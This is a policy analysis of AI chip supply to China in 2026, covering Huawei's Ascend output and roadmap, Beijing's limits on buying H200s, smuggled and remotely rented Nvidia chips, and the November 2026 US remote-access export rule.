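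Evidence from late 2026 suggests Epoch AI's total may be somewhat high. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei cards shipped in the first half of the year, so Huawei would need to ship over 900,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. In Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026), Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that not many 950PRs were on the market yet and that bulk supply of 950DT systems would start around the end of the year. If Huawei delivered no 950DTs in 2026, Epoch AI's figure would fall from 880,000 to about 720,000 H100-equivalents.

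Even the lower figure is nearly twice the CNAS estimate for all of China, which makes past and proposed H200 sales look smaller by comparison. CNAS thought the American cap allowed sales of 850,000 H200s. On the lower figure, those chips would have added roughly as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output, but on CNAS's own figures they would have added twice as much as all of China's. H100-equivalents overstate Huawei's output, though. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, rather than the 80% its specifications imply.

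### Huawei's roadmap to 2030

In September 2026 Huawei moved part of its chip roadmap forward. It now plans to launch the 960DT, the training version of its next chip, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that the training chip is due three quarters earlier than previously planned, but that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand.

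Huawei's 950 chip performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of 8,000. Huawei expects performance to double with the 960 and again with the 970, due in late 2028. The 960 would reach about 16,000, roughly the same as the H200, and the 970 about 32,000. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon in each package, which creates more chances for something to fail.

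Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, about four years after the B200 appeared. It estimates Nvidia's advantage per chip at about 7 times in 2026 and 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor silicon, but it does not expect to do this in an Ascend until 2030.

Huawei's total output may grow slowly at first because the foreign HBM is running out. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2028, little more than Epoch's estimate for 2026. More 950PR-type chips or smuggled memory would raise that figure. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory factories, output would reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

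### What 600,000 H200s would add

Suppose China had put into use the roughly 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong in autumn 2026. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei's output that year, the two models give:

Supply model: 880,000 + 600,000 = 1,480,000

Demand model: (880,000 − 600,000) + 600,000 = 880,000

In the supply model, the H200s increase the new computing power available to China by 68%. In the demand model, customers want a fixed amount of computing power, so each H200 replaces an equal amount from Huawei. Huawei loses 68% of its sales, and China's total doesn't change. If half of the H200s replaced Huawei chips and half were additional, the total would be 1.18 million.

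At $27,000 each, the H200s would cost $16.2 billion, more than the $12 billion of AI chip revenue that Huawei expected for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if Huawei still sold every chip it made, competition from the H200 could force it to lower its prices, leaving it less to invest.

### Training and running models on Chinese chips

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues wrote that using Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Huawei's own researchers did train a model with 718 billion parameters, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 Ascends that year, but they knew the chips and software far better than any customer did.

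DeepSeek released its V4 model in two versions in April 2026. Huawei said its chips had done part of the training for one of them, V4 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. That part could be anything from a short final stage to most of the training. TrendForce reported that both Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could run V4 from the day of its release, whereas chips other than Nvidia's had usually needed months of adaptation.

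In October, *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) described a model for understanding and generating images that its developers had trained, tested and run entirely on Ascends. Adding one line of code redirected most calls meant for Nvidia's software, but the team had to rebuild two parts critical to performance for Huawei's chips. The project is good evidence that outside developers can complete training on Ascends, but it doesn't show that they can do so at the scale of the best language models.

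Running models on Ascend chips has also required special software. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, had only some of the Nvidia version's features, and that these varied from release to release. DeepInfer, the Ascend serving code that DeepSeek published in December, may help. According to Chu's report in the state-run *Global Times*, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026), DeepSeek said its daily operations had shown that Ascend chips could serve models to the highest standard.

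DeepSeek's plan to train V5 on Ascends includes pre-training, according to Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from most of its text. Xu said the 950DT had trained models very well in tests and that he expected many developers to train on it from 2027. No developer outside Huawei is known to have pre-trained a leading language model entirely on Ascends.

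### Which model fits, and for how long

The evidence from 2026 fits the supply model. If demand were the limit, Huawei would have unsold chips, but the 910C had sold out in China by August (Liang 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Huxiu quotes Xu as saying that Huawei supplies as many chips as it can make and exports very few. Huawei has a commercial reason to advertise strong demand, but customers' experience supports Xu. According to the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek warned in April that it could serve V4 only at limited capacity until more Ascend 950s arrived in the second half of the year.

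Chinese demand for large training clusters could far exceed Huawei's output. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, expects that within two years China will have six or seven leading laboratories, each needing a cluster of about 200,000 chips. Together they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million chips, about four times as many as the number of 950DTs Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

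The H20 ban also came too late to explain Huawei's growth in 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, when Chinese companies could buy H20s freely, and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Many of the extra chips contained TSMC dies and foreign HBM that Huawei had acquired before April 2025.

Earlier American restrictions probably pushed Huawei to invest. Its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024. But China could buy weakened Nvidia chips for most of that time, first the A800 and H800 and then the H20, so selling such chips did not remove the incentive to invest. Xu said China could not accept being sold a chip one day and refused it the next, which suggests resuming sales would not restore China's trust.

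The demand model is more convincing about the quality of Huawei's chips than about the number sold. A ban can change who uses Ascends even if Huawei sells the same number. If H200s were plentiful, the best Chinese laboratories would probably train on them and leave Ascends to customers with simpler needs. A ban forces those laboratories to find and fix the problems with Huawei's chips. Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, reports that DeepSeek is helping to shape Huawei's future chips, a closer relationship than a customer usually has with a supplier. Epoch AI thinks this kind of feedback could improve Huawei's products faster than their specifications suggest, but it also thinks the process has barely begun. Huawei counted only 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips in September 2026.

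This learning and investment must eventually make up for the chips China never received if a ban is to leave it with as much computing power as sales would have. Replacing 600,000 H200s over three years would take an extra 200,000 H100-equivalents a year, or a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2028. Huawei cannot increase production that much just by gaining customers while memory supply limits its output. Better software could make up some of the difference by getting more work from each chip.

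The balance could change around the end of the decade. Xu expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand in about 2029, and China's somewhat later. Factories take years to build, so revenue that Huawei gains or loses now could affect its output by then. But Huawei and its suppliers also have government support. A state investment fund has put $2 billion into CXMT, and Beijing's orders to buy domestic chips reserve part of the market for Chinese suppliers even when Nvidia is allowed to sell.

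Until about 2029, withholding Nvidia's chips probably deprives China of more computing power than it helps Huawei add. That depends on the separate controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and manufacturing equipment. If China could import HBM freely, Huawei could make millions more chips, and competition from Nvidia would start to reduce Huawei's sales much sooner.

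## Beijing's limits on buying American chips

A Chinese company needs approval from both Beijing and Washington to buy an American AI chip. Beijing began withholding its approval in the summer of 2025, within weeks of the American decision to allow H20 sales again. Chinese regulators gave their instructions mostly in meetings and unpublished notices, so much of what is known about them comes from reporters' anonymous sources.

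### The H20 in July and August 2025

On 21 July 2025, a week after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden features that let an outsider control a device or copy its data. It suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems for the most sensitive posts. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and hand over supporting documents.

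The CAC did not describe a specific flaw. According to a translation of its statement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location. Two House members had introduced a bill to require this, the Chip Security Act, in May, according to CTV News. The bill was meant to catch smugglers, but it gave the CAC a reason to question chips that Chinese companies bought legally.

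Nvidia denied the allegation at once and later elaborated in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that hidden controls would help hackers, citing the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia objected to controls wired into the chip but accepted optional software that the customer controls. A location check that customers agreed to run would therefore not contradict its denial. Neither side published technical evidence, and any company would struggle to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function.

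A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The CAC opened one into the American memory maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them.

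Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that authorities had also sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. In some of the letters, officials asked why a company bought H20s instead of Chinese chips and whether it had found security problems in them. Tom's Hardware noted that the campaign reportedly covered AMD's AI chips too. In a statement quoted by GDN Online, Nvidia replied that China had never relied on American chips for government operations.

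Later that month the *Financial Times* reported stronger instructions, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. The CAC had reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop ordering H20s until it finished a national security review. The newspaper also reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, had asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Nvidia's results fit this account better than the milder one, since its sales under the August licences came to only about $60 million by January 2026.

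### The RTX Pro 6000D and the first months of the H200

In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told ByteDance, Baidu and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a card with slower memory that Nvidia had designed to meet the April restrictions. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) attributes this to a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources. Days earlier, Beijing had found that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law.

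The order probably cost Nvidia little because few companies wanted the card. Companies were hoping that Washington would allow a better one (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). Three months later, Trump approved the H200.

In the first full week of January 2026, Chinese officials also asked some technology companies to halt H200 orders, according to a report by The Information cited in RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*. The report said Beijing was expected to make companies buy Chinese AI chips as well. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China.

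By mid-May about ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that Beijing had told its technology companies to wait and Huang had joined Trump's trip to Beijing to try to break the deadlock.

### Rationed H200s for training

Beijing relaxed its position in July 2026. Officials planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers of H200s, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek had been told to expect approvals, though each would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs.

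Beijing gave companies permission to use the chips for training but wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference, according to a report by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to the same report. That is less than a tenth of the more than 2 million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered in 2025.

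Even a ration of 200,000 chips could matter a great deal for training. Under the assumptions used earlier for 600,000 chips, one developer with all 200,000 could complete a training run of about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is between a quarter and a half of the size that past growth implies for the largest American runs of 2026. If three companies shared the chips equally, each could complete about a third as many operations in the same time.

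The NDRC had to approve each purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which relayed a *Financial Times* report in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each just received about 10,000 H200s, the first substantial deliveries to the mainland. The *Financial Times* reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, higher than the earlier figure of 75,000. Each company had therefore received about 10% to 13% of its allowance.

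Chinese regulators wanted most of the remaining chips to stay off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong. Companies could in principle use chips in Hong Kong remotely, but Tom's Hardware reported that the city could not power them.

Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland, and that Beijing had let some chips in but had not approved large-scale imports. Reuters did not say who owned the stored chips. At the reported price they would be worth about $16 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales that Nvidia disclosed for the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia had therefore probably not recorded most of them as sales, which is consistent with the *Financial Times* report that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

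The Hong Kong figure is harder to reconcile with the American rules. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export licensing, so the chips should have passed through an American laboratory and incurred the 25% tariff on the way. At $27,000 each, the tariff on 600,000 chips would be about $4 billion. The declared value may have been lower, or the estimate may include chips that had not yet reached Hong Kong. The estimate is best treated as a rough indication of a very large stock.

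### Prices and orders for a weaker card

The shortage on the mainland pushed up prices in the unofficial market. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. That is more than 750,000 yuan, or over $100,000, per chip, including the rest of the server. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China.

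These were asking prices. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the H200 figure does not confirm a sale. It also reports the result of a university purchase on 21 October, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, 42% below the price per chip in the server offer. The two products differ, but the gap suggests that some buyers could get H200s for much less than the widely reported price.

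Chinese companies were also ordering a weaker card, the RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia designed for professional workstations and to comply with American export rules. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported in October that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million of the cards, worth more than $35 billion at about $11,400 each. All Chinese orders together exceeded 6 million cards.

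Nvidia could not make nearly that many. One source said the company could produce at most 3 million in 2027 for the whole world, and another said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they had requested. If that range applied to all Chinese orders, 300,000 to 600,000 cards would reach China. A November report put the share at about 1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. At that rate, China would get about 60,000.

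Customers who know they will get a small fraction of their order have a reason to over-order, so the 6 million figure exaggerates demand. To stay exempt, a workstation card must have a TPP below 4,800, about 30% of an H200's, so even 600,000 cards would add less computing power than about 180,000 H200s.

The companies wanted the cards mainly for inference, for which Beijing preferred Chinese chips. Stan reports that the companies' hopes for stronger chips had faded since 2025, while computing power stayed scarce. Deliveries were due to start in early 2027, so the orders do not show whether Beijing would let the cards in.

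The evidence for the main figures varies in strength:

| Figure | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No H200s sold to China | February 2026 | A named US official, speaking to Congress |
| Fewer than 200,000 H200s to be approved | July 2026 | The Information; no official confirmation |
| About 10,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent | August 2026 | *Financial Times*, two unnamed people |
| About 10,000 H200s each for several large companies | November 2026 | Reuters, one unnamed person |
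| $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in a quarter | November 2026 | Nvidia, on the record |
| 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong | November 2026 | Reuters, two unnamed people |
| More than 6 million yuan for an H200 server | October 2026 | Reuters, one unnamed person; an asking price |
| 437,350 yuan for an H200 card | October 2026 | A university's purchase result |
| More than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s ordered by three companies | October 2026 | Reuters, two unnamed people |
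| 5% to 10% of RTX Pro 5500 orders to be filled | October 2026 | Reuters, one unnamed person |

### Why Beijing limited purchases

Protecting Chinese chipmakers is the motive that best fits the questions officials asked. They asked why a company could not use a domestic chip, and they reserved inference, which Chinese chips already handle fairly well, for domestic suppliers. Analysts told Feng that the limited H200 purchases would ease the shortage of training chips while Chinese manufacturers developed better ones.

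Huawei was already selling every AI chip it could make, so Beijing's limits could not have done much for its sales in 2026. Protecting Chinese chipmakers makes more sense as a policy for later years. It assures factories that they will have customers when their output grows, and keeps programmers using Chinese chips in the meantime. If this is the main motive, Beijing is likely to approve fewer H200 purchases as Huawei's training chips become plentiful.

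Fear of another American cut-off would also explain why Beijing wants companies to use Chinese chips. Washington had banned the H20 after allowing it for more than a year, and could do the same with the H200. However, a chip already in a Chinese data centre keeps working after a ban. A government worried only about future supplies might have taken all 600,000 chips from Hong Kong while it could. Beijing's refusal suggests that it was also worried about the software that companies would write for them, or that it wanted to protect domestic suppliers. A credible American promise of long-term supply would help distinguish these motives, because it should reduce the fear of a cut-off but not the wish to protect Huawei.

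Beijing may also have been bargaining. Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the H20 summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm. According to Geopolitechs, China's commerce ministry had denied ever asking for the H20's return, which made it harder for American negotiators to present the chip as a concession. Washington offered the H200 after China turned away the H20. Refusing the first chip may have won China a better one, but Trump also had domestic reasons to approve the H200, including Huang's lobbying. The clearest sign of bargaining would be a large release of chips from Hong Kong soon after an American concession, such as one on high-bandwidth memory.

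The security explanation has the most official support, since the CAC stated it publicly and Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) repeated it. It is plausible for government work, where the guidance was strictest, because most governments would hesitate to run sensitive systems on a rival's chips even without proof of a backdoor. It could also explain part of the preference for Chinese chips in inference, since chips used for inference handle users' questions and documents, and a remote shutdown would interrupt a public service.

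Security is a weaker explanation for the limits as a whole. The campaign reportedly extended to AMD, although the CAC had made accusations only about Nvidia's H20. Officials later let leading AI companies train on the H200 but published no finding that Nvidia's chips were safe. A published technical flaw, followed by a ban on every use of the affected chips, would be much stronger evidence of a security motive.

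These motives are compatible, and may have differed between agencies. The CAC is responsible for data security, while the NDRC plans industrial development. Self-sufficiency, which combines protecting domestic chipmakers with the fear of losing access to American chips, explains more of the pattern than security or bargaining does. Bargaining may have influenced when Beijing tightened or relaxed its limits.

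The RTX Pro 5500 should provide another test of Beijing's priorities in 2027. If Beijing blocks a weak inference card while Chinese companies are short of chips, protecting domestic chipmakers or national security will look more important than easing the shortage. If it allows the card, the shortage was probably serious enough to outweigh both concerns.

### Effects on dependence and computing power

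Beijing's limits are a serious problem for the lock-in argument. Despite American permission, there were almost no sales for about seven months after Trump's announcement, and the rationing that followed kept the H200's user base narrow.

The companies' behaviour still supports part of the argument. They ordered huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, even weak ones, and some sellers thought they could triple the price of an H200 server. Part of this demand came from a general shortage, which would raise the price of any usable chip. The RTX Pro 5500 orders are especially ambiguous evidence of dependence on Nvidia, because Chinese chips can do the same work. H200 prices are better evidence, because Chinese chips were still much weaker at training. Comparing those prices with the resale price of Huawei's chips, adjusted for speed, would show how much extra buyers pay for Nvidia's software and reliability.

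Beijing's caution also suggests that it worried about lock-in. If it had thought Chinese developers could easily leave CUDA, it would have had less reason to keep 600,000 useful chips waiting in Hong Kong. Supporters of sales can argue that Washington undermined its own strategy by banning the H20 and then announcing that it wanted Chinese developers addicted. Steady sales with less publicity might have met less resistance. But the Micron review came two years before those remarks, and Beijing had long been funding domestic chipmakers, so a quieter American policy would probably have softened the limits but not removed them.

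For the argument that the US should deny China advanced chips, the main consequence of Beijing's limits is that China got far less computing power than the January 2026 rule allowed. The roughly 89,000 H200s that Nvidia appears to have sold in the quarter to October would add about 10% to Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, and Beijing's full ration would add at most 23%. The American cap, as CNAS calculated it, would have allowed more than four times that ration.

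The American rule did not cause that shortfall, though, and Beijing could end it whenever it decided that its developers needed the chips more than Huawei needed protection. The licences let Chinese officials wait to see how well Huawei's next chips trained large models before deciding how many H200s to admit. They would not have had that choice without the licences, and Nvidia's halt in November 2026 removed it for the time being, at least for chips that Nvidia had not yet sold.

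## Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

Chinese companies still had access to American chips after Nvidia's halt in November 2026. Smugglers divert banned chips to China, which breaks American law. Data-centre owners in other countries also rent Chinese companies chips that never enter China, which was mostly legal until November 2026.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip that Chinese companies could use at roughly the end of 2025. In H100-equivalents, its estimates were:

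| Source | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these figures, smuggled and rented chips supplied about half of China's computing power. A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated the total from the computing power that Chinese models need and got nearly the same result. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) put the share at almost half. By comparison, Nvidia appears to have sold about 89,000 licensed H200s in the quarter to October 2026.

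### How many chips smugglers moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that prosecutors and reporters uncover. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, the median of 660,000 H100-equivalents mentioned earlier, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and combined them. One calculation started from alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, which involved almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced that number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had noticed. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, for example, the total would be:

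100,000 ÷ 0.25 = 400,000

The total would be 1 million if the detection rate were 10%, and 125,000 if it were 80%. Epoch AI considered that whole range plausible, which is the main reason its estimate is so wide. This calculation gave a median of 530,000.

The other calculation started with dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by each dealer's annual sales (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips), then added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers. The median estimate was 700,000. The two results are close, but they are partly based on the same cases.

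Older estimates are lower but compatible with the newer ones. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both used parts of the CNAS model, so the agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

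A single case can also change estimates of smuggling. American prosecutors have charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. In response, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, though Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did. The Supermicro case and the suspicions about Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and neither has been proved in court.

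Customs records provide evidence that does not depend on allegations. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the value per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for recording where goods came from, but a sixfold difference is large.

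The shipments that researchers can trace individually are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. Malaysian officials stopped a single shipment worth almost as much, $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia had begun requiring permits to ship American AI chips in 2025.

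### The allegations about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American officials suspect it of diverting some of its chips to China. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Singapore investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and that Malaysia was investigating whether chips had been re-exported. According to Grunewald, the US Justice Department took over an inquiry that the Commerce Department had begun.

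The suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips to China rests partly on a difference between two counts of its Nvidia GPUs. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware, including at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The difference does not show that the other 50,000 went to China, because they could have been in storage, at sites outside the inventory or with lawful buyers. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went there. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, but such ties would not prove diversion either.

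Huang's brief resignation in November followed scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. In December Huang told senators he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia would continue to investigate and cooperate with any government inquiry. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting or would divert them. That could be true even if some chips reached China, because it is a claim about what Nvidia believed.

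In his testimony, he also accepted that smuggling was a real problem, writing that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He had previously spent years insisting that there was no evidence of it, according to Grunewald.

The case also exposed a dispute inside the administration. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, the trade truce affected enforcement as well as licensing.

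### Renting chips abroad

A company that rents chips sends its data and programs over a network to a data centre abroad. It trains the model on the chips there, then downloads the finished parameters.

The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the legality of renting chips abroad to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules. Selling chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still required a licence, as BIS guidance confirmed in May 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent a server in Malaysia without a licence, even though selling the same server to its Malaysian subsidiary would require one.

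The largest Chinese companies used Nvidia chips abroad. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Together, those Blackwell chips have the computing power of about 35,000 H100s.

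Estimates of the total rented abroad are less certain than those for smuggling. ChinaTalk added up ranges for known projects, then allowed for unreported ones. The biggest known project is a ByteDance cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated a minimum and a maximum for the computing power Chinese companies rent. The minimum, based on reported deals, was 670,000 H100-equivalents. For the maximum, King started with the 20 million sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracted those belonging to companies that do not rent out chips, those sold to China and those reserved for leading American AI developers. That left about 9 million that Chinese companies could in theory have rented. King thought the true figure was probably near the minimum. Cloud companies could narrow the range, but the four largest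 American ones would not tell ChinaTalk how much they supplied to Chinese customers.

Chinese developers who want to use rented chips for large training runs probably face a bigger obstacle in the chips being spread over many sites and owners than in their distance from China. ChinaTalk doubted that such runs were possible because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centres. But the heaviest traffic during training is between chips in the same building, so the customer's distance matters little.

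Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) also reported signs in Chinese models that their developers had used Blackwell chips, but these signs do not show whether the developers rented the chips or bought them from smugglers.

Rented chips make a large difference to estimates of the American lead. King puts the stock of the main American cloud companies at about 16 million H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's figures imply that about 1.8 million were in China. Moving 1 million rented ones from the American total to the Chinese total gives:

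Chips in China only: 16 million ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 9

With rented chips: 15 million ÷ 2.8 million ≈ 5

In the rough calculation used earlier, that would shorten China's lag from about nine months to seven. Some of the rented chips belong to companies in Japan or Southeast Asia, which would leave the American advantage slightly larger.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended the general freedom to rent advanced chips remotely. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

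An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million. For H200s, that is:

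12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Under the assumptions used earlier, 760 H200s training a model for 100 days would do about an eighth of the computation that outside estimates give for GPT-4. The rule therefore doesn't affect small customers. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would amount to about 45 times the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

A data centre that bought its chips to serve other customers also needs a licence if it later begins supplying Chinese companies above the threshold. It does not need one for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users. That exception could be hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model.

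Data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the listed countries. Newsday reports that data centres serving companies from those countries must identify their end users. This should give BIS information it lacked when ChinaTalk and King made their estimates.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, provided the exporter or other party moving the chips meets reporting requirements. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and further licence requirements.

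According to its text, the rule took effect when the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, published it on 19 November. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". News reports disagreed about the starting date. Newsday wrote on 16 November that the rule had taken effect immediately, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that companies with pending or ongoing sales had 90 days to get licences.

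That deadline matters because, according to the Carnegie Endowment, much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers under five- to seven-year contracts. The penalty is a stronger deterrent for data centres that want to keep buying American chips than for those that already have all the chips they need.

### Tracking chips after a sale

One way to enforce the controls is to check where chips are after they are sold. Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but did not describe how it worked.

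A common proposal for checking a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 kilometres, which is consistent with a data centre in Johor. An answer from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may have caused the delay.

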